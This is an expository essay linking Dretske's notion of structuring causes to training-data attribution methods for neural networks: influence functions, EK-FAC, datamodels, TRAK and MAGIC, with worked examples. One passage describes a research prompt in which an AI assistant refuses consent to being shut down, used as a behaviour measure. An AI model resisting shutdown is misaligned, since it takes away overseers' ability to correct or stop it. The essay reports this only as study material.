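# Training-data attribution and Dretske's structuring causes: explaining a model's behavior by its training history

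## What is a structuring cause, and how could a trained network have one?

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's behavior. For example, researchers might ask how likely a language model would have been to give a certain answer if some documents had been missing from its training data. This is a causal question about the model's past, and the American philosopher Fred Dretske asked a similar one about animals in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished the triggering cause of a piece of behavior, which is the event that sets it off, from its structuring causes, which are the earlier events that explain why the animal responds to such a trigger in that way rather than another.

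On this division, a prompt looks like a triggering cause and a training run like a structuring cause. But Dretske's account requires more. He wanted an animal's history to show how the meaning of an internal state can help explain what the animal does, and only some histories have the right form to show this.

### The thermostat and its wiring

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who wired the thermostat to the heater, perhaps years earlier, which explains why the heater comes on rather than the washing machine. Ludwig adds that the electrician's movements were also an ordinary triggering cause of the connection itself. They count as a structuring cause only in relation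 to a later effect, the heater's coming on, which could not happen without the connection.

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives a stranger example. On a warm day, a friend's garage door opens. The heat has bent a strip of two metals in the thermostat, closing a circuit and sending current to the door's motor. These steps don't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door. Perhaps the friend found that an open door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Perhaps somebody connected the two as a joke. The circuit could be identical in all these cases, so even a complete inspection of it would not reveal its history.

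Dretske used the term "structuring cause" a little loosely. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) calls the movement of a computer mouse the triggering cause of the cursor's movement and counts hardware and programming conditions as the structuring causes. Unlike the electrician's work, those conditions still exist when the cursor moves. The 1988 book allows a structuring cause to be either a present condition or the history behind it. In a neural network, the present condition is the network's settings, which are like the wire, and the history is the training that produced them, which is like the electrician's work. Training data has an explanatory role only on the historical reading.

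### From correlation to meaning

Dretske became interested in wiring because of a puzzle about reasons. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Nerve impulses and muscle contractions already account for all his bodily movements, so it is unclear what is left for the belief to explain. Dretske answered that the impulses explain the movement as it happens, while the belief helps explain why his nervous system links those impulses to that movement.

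Dretske's account depends on treating behavior as a process in which an internal state, C, causes an output, M. When a rat presses a lever, something inside the rat makes its paw move. If an experimenter pushes the paw down, the paw may move in the same way, but the rat has not done anything. The movement is therefore only part of the behavior. To explain the behavior is to explain why C causes M, which can mean explaining either what triggered the process or why C is connected to M.

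The next ingredient is indication. C indicates an outside condition, F, when C reliably correlates with F, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth, whether or not anyone interprets the ring. Philosophers who explain Dretske's view differ on how strong the correlation must be. Lockery and Stich require a strong or lawful one. Ludwig requires that F have probability one given C and certain fixed background conditions, and notes that Dretske made this explicit only in a 1990 reply to critics. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, uses a conditional, that C would not have occurred unless F had, and stresses that it may hold only locally. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in Dretske's neighborhood, but not in places where animals regularly lean on the buttons.

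The choice matters for trained networks because an internal state of a language model is unlikely to correlate perfectly with anything outside the model. A reader who insists on probability one could therefore dismiss most claims of indication before looking at any evidence. Dependable correlation in the circumstances where the learning took place is a weaker standard, but researchers can measure it.

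Smoke indicates fire whether or not any creature responds to it, so indication alone need not affect behavior. Dretske added a step he called recruitment, in which C gains control of M during learning because C indicates F. From then on, he held, C has the function of indicating F, roughly as a thermostat's strip has the function of indicating temperature. A state with such a function can fail at it. The strip may jam and stay bent in a cold room, and an animal's internal state may occur when F is absent. This possibility of error separates representing F from merely indicating it. Dretske took an internal state that represents F and steers behavior to be a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

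### The rat and the light

An engineer who already had beliefs and purposes chose the thermostat's strip for what it indicates. Dretske needed a case without such a person doing the choosing, and he found it in animal conditioning. In the apparatus Stich describes, an experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light in a rat's cage and closes a second switch, which connects a bar to a food dispenser, so pressing the bar produces food only while the light is on.

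At first, the rat has a perceptual state, C, that occurs when the light is on but does not make the rat press anything. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, C causes the pressing movement, M. The rat has many other internal states, which correlate with sounds or with the warmth of the cage, but none of them comes to cause M. C does because it indicates F, the light's being on, and food followed M only when F held.

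According to Lockery and Stich, this explanation implies that if the reward had not depended on the light, the state indicating the light would not have come to cause pressing. The change is narrow, because the rat could still receive just as much food for pressing, but at times unrelated to the light. It would presumably still learn to press the bar, but it would have no reason to press when the light came on.

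Dretske's account seems to cover learning that only strengthens an existing connection, even though the thermostat example suggests adding a new wire. Lockery and Stich looked at the best-understood case of their day, the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. When experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the animal's response to that neuron grew stronger, while its response to another sensory neuron, whose activity they had not paired with the shock, did not. The change took place at an existing junction between the sensory neuron and a motor neuron. Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account can easily accommodate this, since it requires only that what C indicates should explain why learning favored C over its rivals. That makes it easier to apply the account to a neural network,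 where training also adjusts connections that exist from the start.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the calculation, and its activations are the intermediate results, which differ from one input to the next. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of what networks learn about grammar, describes a network's internal states as lists (vectors) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network performs arithmetic on these lists, governed by millions of weights. Large language models now have many billions of them.

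A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "statistical relationship" might split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The loss is a number that measures the mismatch, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If that probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In its simplest form a gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers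 the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. One step usually averages over a batch of examples, and a full training run has a very large number of steps.

Most of them belong to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on smaller and more selective material. In one common kind of fine-tuning, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the language model's weights.

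The result of training depends on chance as well as on the data. Developers fill the weights with random numbers before training starts, and they usually shuffle the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights, and the two models may answer particular questions differently even if they perform equally well overall. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. A document in the training data can then affect an answer only through its earlier effect on the weights, unless the document is also in the model's input.

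### Finding C, M and F in a language model

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes the most direct case that a trained network can satisfy Dretske's conditions. Butlin restates them in three parts: an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin applies them to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After some training, certain patterns of activation correlate with pictures of pandas and cause the network to assign a high probability to the label "panda". Training tends to preserve the weights responsible because the patterns correlate with pandas.

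Butlin argues from how the training procedure works and did not locate a panda pattern and follow its development. As a claim about the general form of the explanation, his argument seems to me as right as the rat story, which also rests on a schematic picture of what goes on inside.

Butlin counts the result against Dretske's theory of agency, because AlexNet pursues no goal and few people would call it an agent. But the result also means that a network's behavior can have a structuring explanation of Dretske's kind even if the network has no goals and nothing worth calling a belief. Dretske might have disagreed. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning, although his 1988 book mentions learning in connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's models.

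For a language model, an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Williams discusses, supplies a plausible C. The prompt gives Paris as the capital of France and then asks for the capital of Poland. In certain layers the model adds a particular vector to its activations. It answers "Warsaw" with this addition and "Poland" without it. Inserting the same vector while the model processed other prompts tended to turn "China" into "Beijing", though often the capital only rose in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases the insertion had no effect. The vector still fits beside the older examples because it is an internal state with a demonstrated influence on an output.

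| | Thermostat | Rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering cause | The temperature drops | The light comes on | A prompt asks for Poland's capital |
| C | Bend in the metal strip | Perceptual state | Vector added in certain layers |
| M | The heater comes on | The paw presses the bar | "Warsaw" becomes the likeliest answer |
| F | The room is cold | The light is on | The text calls for a capital city |
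| Structuring cause | An electrician's work | Food that depended on the light | Gradient steps on texts about capitals |

The last entry in the language model's column is a conjecture because the experiment did not examine where the vector came from. The match is also imprecise in several places.

One of them is F. The table gives it as a condition of the text, but one might prefer a condition of the world, such as which city really is the capital. To separate the two, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and for a while most people have not heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong but correctly predicts what people are likely to write. Pretraining adjusts the weights according to the words that actually follow, whether or not they are true, so Williams takes the task of a purely pretrained model to be producing probable text. Such a model might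 still use an internal map of real countries and capitals to do this, so its task does not settle which kind of condition F is.

Human feedback is the best candidate for giving a model a function that concerns the world, because raters can mark an answer down for being false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also take this view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, and add that even pretraining connects a model to the world indirectly, through people who wrote about what they had seen or heard. An indirect connection can be enough for people, most of whom have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. However, raters reward what they believe is true, so where they share a mistake, training favors the mistake. The rat example has a similar problem, which Stich raised as an objection to Dretske, because the rat's C indicates a closed switch and available food as well as the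 light.

Pretraining also differs from the rat's reinforcement. The rat gets food only after pressing the bar, but in pretraining the correct token arrives whatever the model's output was, and the gradient step directly raises that token's probability. As Butlin puts it, this kind of feedback specifies the right output, whereas a reward only scores the output that occurred. In this respect pretraining is closer to the conditioning of Pavlov's dog, which got meat powder after the bell no matter what it did. This need not be a problem for Dretske's account, since Lockery and Stich argue that it fits Pavlov's kind of conditioning equally well. Training on human feedback is closer to the rat's case, because the model produces a response and then receives a score. Neither case requires the network to want a low loss or a high score.

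The comparison may be weakest at C itself. The rat could see the light before it learned anything about the bar, so learning could recruit an existing indicator. A network with random starting weights has few useful indicators, so the same gradient steps have to build both the state that picks out requests for capitals and that state's influence on the answer. Dretske wrote as though C acquires its meaning at a definite moment, but in a network there may be no such moment, only a correlation and a causal link that grow stronger together over many thousands of steps. Fine-tuning starts with better indicators, so it looks more like recruitment in his sense.

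### The three claims in a structuring explanation

With these allowances, a structuring explanation of a model's behavior makes three claims:

1. Past data made C cause M.
2. C indicated F during training.
3. C came to cause M because it indicated F.

Dretske would add to these three claims that C represents F once all of them hold. But C indicated F before it acquired the function of indicating F, and Ludwig turned this point into an objection.

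The claims need separate evidence. The second could be true of a state that affects nothing, because recovering information from a network's internal state does not establish that the network uses it, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* notes. The first two can also both be true while the third is false. For example, an electrician who means to connect the doorbell to the garage door might pick up the thermostat's wire by mistake. The electrician's work would make the thermostat's strip control the door, and the strip indicated the temperature all along, but what it indicates would not be the reason for the connection.

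A model could have a history like that. Suppose an activation pattern occurs with both medical questions and formal prose, and makes the model's answers cautious. The training data produced this link, and the pattern did indicate medical questions. But if caution in the training texts accompanied formal prose on every subject, medicine had nothing to do with how the link arose. Claiming that it did implies a counterfactual like the rat's, that the pattern would not have come to produce cautious answers if the texts had been just as cautious overall but no more cautious about medicine than about anything else.

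## How is a training example's effect on a model's behavior estimated?

One could test a claim like this by rewriting the texts, training the model again and comparing its answers. Most attribution methods start from a simpler change, which is to leave out one training example. If f is the behavior measure, the single number that stands for the behavior in question, then

effect of an example = f after training with the example − f after training without it

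Researchers have to choose f. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a particular response after a particular prompt. In one prompt, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks whether it consents, and in the response the assistant refuses. A training example with a positive effect made that refusal more likely. If f is instead the loss on a test question, a positive effect means the example made the model's answer worse. Published formulas also differ in sign because some papers report the effect of removing an example.

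Computing each example's effect directly takes a separate training run. This is just about possible for small models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier in 17 seconds on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. Even at that speed, one run per image would take one graphics processor about ten days. For large language models, Grosse and colleagues (2023) put the cost of a single pretraining run in the millions of dollars. At one million dollars a run, leaving out each of a million documents in turn would cost a trillion dollars.

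### The influence function

The usual shortcut is to estimate how the model's behavior would change if an example counted slightly less in training. Statisticians call this estimate an influence function. Frank Hampel described it in 1974 in work on robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

Suppose that training minimizes the total loss over all the examples, with each example's loss multiplied by an importance weight. These weights are separate from the network's own weights, and in ordinary training they all equal 1. Let w be the importance weight of one example, z. Setting w to 0 leaves z out. The derivation then takes four steps.

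1. Write θ for the network weights that training finds, which depend on w. At a minimum, the total loss has zero slope in every direction, so

   (sum of ∇L over the other examples) + w ∇L(z) = 0

   Here ∇L(z), the gradient, lists how fast the loss on z changes with each network weight.

2. This equation holds for every value of w, so the left side must stay at zero as w changes. Changing w affects it directly, by rescaling ∇L(z), and indirectly, by moving θ. The two changes have to cancel:

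   H × (dθ/dw) + ∇L(z) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how quickly the gradient changes with the network's weights.

3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

   dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

4. By the chain rule, the behavior measure changes at the rate

   df/dw = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If training really does reach a unique minimum of a smooth loss, nothing so far is approximate. The approximation is to take this slope at w = 1, where every ingredient comes from the model already trained, and to assume that it stays the same all the way down to w = 0. Since w falls by exactly 1, the slope is also the estimated effect:

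estimated effect of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Koh and Liang use the average loss over the n examples, which introduces a factor of 1/n but gives the same answer.

In this formula, −∇L(z) is the direction in which z pulls the network weights. The pull is generally stronger the worse the model predicts z. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. When z counts for less in the training loss, the weights shift until the pulls cancel out again.

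H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move. The flatter the loss is in a direction, the farther they must move in that direction to restore the balance. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pull moves the weights a hundred times as far in the flatter direction. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of z. ∇f then converts the movement of the weights into a change in behavior. An example can move the weights a long way and still have no effect on f, if f does not depend on the direction of the movement.

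The curvature term, H⁻¹, can change whether a training example seems to help or harm a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined its prediction for one picture of a 7. When they left out H⁻¹, every 7 in the training data seemed to help this prediction and every 1 seemed to harm it. When they included H⁻¹, many of the pictures that seemed harmful were 7s.

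### Three points and a line

A model with a single weight makes it possible to check the estimate by hand. Fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with half the squared error as the loss on each point. The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

θ = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 = 1.643

Without the point (3, 6), the slope θ is 5/5 = 1. Let f = 2θ be the height of the line at x = 2. Since f is 3.286 with the point and 2 without it, the point's true effect on f is 1.286.

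The influence function needs three numbers. ∇f is 2, because f = 2θ. H is the sum of the squares, 14. The gradient of the loss on (3, 6) is x(θx − y) = 3 × (4.929 − 6) = −3.214. The estimated effect is therefore

−2 × (1/14) × (−3.214) = 0.459

This corresponds to a slope of 1.413 without the point, when the true slope is 1. The same calculation for the other points gives smaller errors:

| Point left out | Slope after refitting | Slope by influence estimate | True effect at x = 2 | Estimated effect at x = 2 |
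|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.692 | 1.689 | −0.099 | −0.092 |
| (2, 2) | 1.900 | 1.827 | −0.514 | −0.367 |
| (3, 6) | 1.000 | 1.413 | 1.286 | 0.459 |

The estimates have the right signs and put the points in the right order, but the one for (3, 6) is little more than a third of the true effect. This is because the influence function uses only the slope at w = 1, where w is the importance weight of (3, 6). As w rises from 0 to 1, the line's height at x = 2 climbs quickly at first and has nearly levelled off by w = 1. At w = 0.5 it has already gone from 2 to 2.947, about three quarters of the full effect.

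The curvature and the error at the point both differ between the ends of this range. The point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so without it H is only 5 and the line is much easier to move. A line fitted without (3, 6) misses it by 3, while the line fitted to all three points misses it by only 1.07. Including the point moves the line closer to it, which reduces the error on which its estimated influence depends.

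Statisticians call the fraction 9/14 the point's leverage. For a least-squares line like this one,

estimated effect = (1 − leverage) × true effect

which gives 5/14 × 1.286 = 0.459. The leverages of all the points add up to the number of fitted parameters, here 1. With one slope and a million points, the average leverage would be a millionth and the gap would hardly matter. Neural networks offer no such reassurance, since they can have more weights than training examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ordinary influence functions typically underestimate the effect of removing examples from high-dimensional models, and corrects each example's estimate by its own factor, which is always larger than 1. In the three-point example, the factor for (3, 6) would have to be 14/5.

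A related difficulty in language models is that the gradient of the usual loss on a token shrinks as the model learns to predict that token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that this gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. If training has raised p to 0.99, the factor is 0.01. They therefore compute gradients from the odds, p/(1 − p), which removes the factor. The difficulty matters for a historical explanation because a document may have taught the model something so thoroughly that the document's gradient is almost zero by the end of training.

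Koh and Liang also use influence functions to estimate what would happen if an example were changed rather than removed, by subtracting the effect of the old version from the effect of the new one. Suppose the point (3, 6) had been (3, 3). The estimated effect of (3, 3) is −0.827, and subtracting 0.459, the estimated effect of (3, 6), gives a predicted change of −1.286, which would lower the line's height at x = 2 to 2. That is the correct height, since a line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) has a slope of 1. The estimate is exact here because moving a point vertically leaves the curvature at 14. The counterfactuals about the rat and the cautious medical answers are more like this edit than like a deletion, because they change only what is paired with what. But editing an example can change a network's curvature, as deleting one can, so the estimate is not exact for networks in general.

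### Estimating the curvature of a language model

The formula uses H⁻¹, and H has a row and a column for every network weight. For a model with p weights and n training examples, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) report in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that computing H takes about np² operations, inverting it takes p³, and storing it requires space for p² numbers. For a model with a billion weights, p² is a billion billion.

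The formula can also fail in principle, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network may have many equally good minima. H can then have directions with no curvature, where the formula would move the weights infinitely far, or with negative curvature, where it would move them the wrong way. The standard fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add damping. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near the trained values, and never has negative curvature. Damping adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the formula multiplies a pull by at most 100, even in a flat direction.

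These repairs change the counterfactual. Grosse and colleagues, following earlier work by Juhan Bae and others, explain that the repaired formula approximates a small adjustment to the finished model rather than retraining from scratch. The adjustment, called the proximal Bregman response function, takes account of the added or removed example while penalizing changes to the weights and to the outputs on the training data. They expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. This is a serious gap in the search for a structuring cause, because the history of an internal state C may include such a reorganization. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid assuming that training has reached a minimum by differentiating exactly through every step of the training run.

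Even the repaired matrix is far too large to invert, but the formula uses the inverse only in the product of H⁻¹ with ∇f, which is a single list of numbers. Researchers can then score each training example by multiplying this list with the example's gradient. Koh and Liang computed the product by a series of small corrections, much as one can find 1 divided by 0.5 without doing any division, by adding up 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... until the sum is close enough to 2. Each correction takes about as much computation as computing a gradient, and large models can need thousands of corrections for every behavior measure.

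The alternative that takes the least computation is to treat the curvature as the same in every direction. H⁻¹ then drops out, leaving a comparison between two gradients. This comparison also has a separate justification, because one training step on z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η ∇L(z), and so changes f by about −η ∇f · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these changes at several points during training. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) uses a simpler version that compares gradients only at the end of training and ignores their lengths. Ignoring the lengths stops a few very large gradients from dominating the results, but the scores then only rank the examples and don't estimate how much f would change. The paper also tests TrackStar, which estimates a rough curvature matrix from compressed gradients.

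Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps more of the curvature matrix's structure. A layer that turns M input activations into P outputs has M × P weights. For a single token, each weight's gradient is the activation at its input multiplied by the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, and treats different layers as independent too, so for each layer it needs only an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the output gradients. If M is 1,000 and P is 4,000, the layer's full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 17 million in total.

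The two small matrices determine directions in the space of weights and a curvature along each. EK-FAC (the E stands for "eigenvalue-corrected") keeps the directions but measures the curvatures from the data, which takes another pass through the training examples. The extra pass may not always be worthwhile. In a small check on a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

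Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to take influence functions from models with 300 million weights, the previous limit, to a language model with 52 billion. Curvature then no longer required the most computation. Scoring a training document also requires its gradient, and computing gradients for an entire pretraining collection takes as much computation as pretraining. They tried searching only the 10,000 documents whose words best matched the prompt and response, but this misses any document that is related in meaning but shares few words. Their other solution was to compress the lists for many prompts so that they all fit in memory together, and compute each document's gradient once for the whole batch. They still searched only part of the pretraining data, and they left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

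Because K-FAC and EK-FAC treat the layers separately, a document's score is a sum of contributions from each layer, and it can be split further among the document's tokens. But a token's contribution is not the effect of deleting that token, since the token's gradient also depends on the tokens around it.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues went back to retraining but arranged it so that every run gives information about every example. They trained many classifiers, each on a random selection of the training pictures, and recorded how each one handled a given test picture. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the result from the list of pictures in the selection:

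predicted f = constant + sum of the scores of the included examples

This formula, the datamodel, uses only whether each picture was included, not what it shows. A picture's score is roughly the difference that including it makes, averaged over many selections of the other pictures.

They measured the model's behavior by a margin, its raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. This keeps information about confidence that a record of right and wrong answers would discard. They also added a penalty that pushes small attribution scores to zero, because they assumed that, for any given test picture, most training pictures have no effect on the model's behavior.

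"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. This is six times as many runs as leaving out each picture once, but each picture is present in about 150,000 of the runs and absent from the rest, so chance differences between runs largely average out. The same classifiers can be used for every test picture, and only the fitting has to be repeated.

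The three-point example shows how a datamodel score differs from a leave-one-out effect. The line can be fitted to seven different selections of at least one point. A linear datamodel (without the penalty) fitted to the seven resulting heights at x = 2 has a constant of 2.36 and scores of −0.16 for (1, 1), −0.37 for (2, 2) and 1.53 for (3, 6). The score for (3, 6) is larger than its leave-one-out effect of 1.29 because it also reflects smaller selections, where fewer other points influence the line. For example, adding (3, 6) to (1, 1) alone raises the line's height at x = 2 by 1.8.

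Averaging over selections is especially useful when examples duplicate each other. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and a model learns the fact if it sees either one. Leaving out one document changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though the model would not know the fact if both were left out. If f is 1 when the model knows the fact and 0 when it doesn't, random half-size selections give each document a score of about 0.5. The scores add up to about 1, the correct effect of removing both.

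### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to predict the results of retraining about as well as datamodels do, using only a handful of trained models. It replaces the network with a much simpler model for which a good leave-one-out formula already exists.

Near its trained weights θ*, a network's output is approximately a linear function of its weights:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + ∇f · (θ − θ*)

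With f defined as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, this turns the network into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The input for each example is the gradient of f instead of the original picture or sentence.

These gradients are as long as the list of network weights. TRAK shortens each one by multiplying it with a random matrix, so that a gradient with a billion entries might become a list of a few thousand. By a result called the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, such random projections approximately preserve the products between gradients, and the scores depend on the gradients only through those products. The curvature matrix now has a few thousand rows instead of a billion, so a computer can invert it directly. An example's score is

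(projected gradient for the behavior) · (curvature)⁻¹ (projected gradient for the example) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the example's own correct label. As Park and colleagues note, this is an influence function with a Gauss-Newton curvature matrix. The formula they began with also divides by one minus a leverage term, just the correction that the point (3, 6) needed. They dropped it after finding that it made little difference in their experiments. The projection may help to explain this, since it leaves fewer parameters for the leverages to add up to.

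TRAK also averages over several models to reduce the effect of training randomness on the scores. Each model trains on a different random part of the data, partly to deal with duplicated examples. TRAK then sets small scores to zero.

### What each method assumes, costs and returns

| Method | Assumption | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | None about the shape of the loss | One training run per example | The effect itself |
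| Gradient similarity | Equal curvature in all directions | One gradient per example | A ranking, if gradient lengths are ignored |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | A small change near the trained weights, and independent layers | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per example | An estimated effect, divisible by layer and token |
| Linear datamodel | Effects that add up | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs | An average effect over random selections |
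| TRAK | A nearly linear network and low leverage | A few training runs, with one gradient per example for each | Scores whose sums rank possible training sets |

Influence functions and datamodels both approximate the complicated relationship between training data and behavior with a linear one. An influence function extrapolates from the slope at the full training set, so it is best suited to small changes to that set. A datamodel is the best linear fit over many subsets of the training data, none of which need be close to the full set. It can therefore be more useful for large changes, but a score learned from half-size subsets may be inaccurate for removing a single example from the full set.

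Like TRAK, both also predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the members' scores. Dretske's kind of explanation usually concerns a group, such as all the occasions when food followed a press in the light, or all the cautious texts about medicine. If the members have an effect only in combination, no set of individual scores can describe that effect exactly. In the three-point example, removing both (1, 1) and (2, 2) raises the line's height at x = 2 by 0.71. The influence estimates add up to a rise of only 0.46, and even the true leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.61.

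## How well do the estimates predict what retraining would produce?

Refitting a line to three points is easy, so errors in its influence estimates are easy to find. Finding the errors for a neural network means retraining it. Researchers usually retrain on random subsets of the data, because leaving out a single example often changes a network's behavior by less than training randomness does. The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which takes four steps:

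1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the behavior measure, f.
3. Predict f for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted f and again by actual f, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the rankings are identical, and guessing scores 0 on average. Papers usually report the average LDS over many behaviors, such as the losses on several hundred test pictures.

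The LDS tests the order of the predictions, not their size. In the three-point example, leaving out (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 6) gives a height at x = 2 of 3.38, 3.80 or 2.00, respectively. The influence estimates predict 3.38, 3.65 and 2.83. These are in the right order, so the LDS is 1 despite the large error for (3, 6). The LDS also tests only sums of individual scores, so, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, it cannot distinguish accounts of the data that give the same individual scores but different joint effects.

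Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the subsets differ. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets that each keep half of the training data, while some of the tests below remove only 1%. Removing half the data is a much larger change, so a straight-line estimate is more likely to fail.

Training randomness also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that

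observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise ratio / runs per subset)

The noise ratio is the variance in f due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. A ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 has an estimated typical ratio of 3.43. At that ratio, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. For the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the ratio is 0.39, so a perfect method could score 0.85 with one run per subset. A low published score may therefore partly reflect noise in the test. Vary and colleagues correct for this noise by estimating it from as few as two runs per subset.

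### Early doubts about influence functions

Influence functions did badly in early comparisons with retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested them on networks trained on a classic dataset of iris flowers, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The estimated and actual effects of removing training points had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also poor for networks more than about five layers deep. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset made up of images, they found that the retraining results were noisy too.

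Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the disagreement to three differences between the estimate and retraining:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas an influence function describes a small change to weights that training has already found. A network with many equally good minima can end up at a different one when it starts again.
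- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the trained ones.
- Developers usually stop training early. If they remove an example and then train to a minimum, much of the change comes from the extra training.

Two sources of ordinary error remain, the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inversion of the curvature matrix. In most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these were at least ten times smaller than the other three. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function, the small adjustment to a finished model, rather than the result of retraining. For the removal of an example z from n training examples, the adjusted network weights are those that minimize

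(average change in outputs on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained weights)²

The first term uses the loss function to measure how far the outputs have moved from the trained model's. The minus sign in the second term favors weights that predict z worse, as if the model had partly forgotten it. The third term is the damping.

This quantity is useful for finding mislabeled examples, as Bae and colleagues point out, but it has a weaker connection to the model's history. Suppose that a few early documents lead a language model to form its vector for capital cities, and thousands of later documents rely on the vector and refine it. Near the end of training, the later documents would keep the vector in place, so forgetting the early ones would barely change it. Retraining without the early documents might produce a model that answers the same questions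 differently, or it might produce the same vector a little later. The proximal Bregman response function cannot distinguish these possibilities, and a structuring explanation depends on which one would occur.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, follows the history itself. A training run is a long chain of arithmetic in which each gradient step turns the current network weights and a batch of examples into new network weights. Calculus can therefore give the derivative of the finished model's behavior with respect to any example's importance weight. MAGIC starts from the finished model and works backward, doing three things at each step:

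1. It loads the network weights and the batch from that step.
2. It calculates how fast f would change if each example in the batch had counted slightly more at that step, and adds the result to the example's running total.
3. It calculates how fast f would change if the network weights had been slightly different before the step, which it needs for the preceding step.

When MAGIC reaches the start of training, each running total is the estimated effect of an example.

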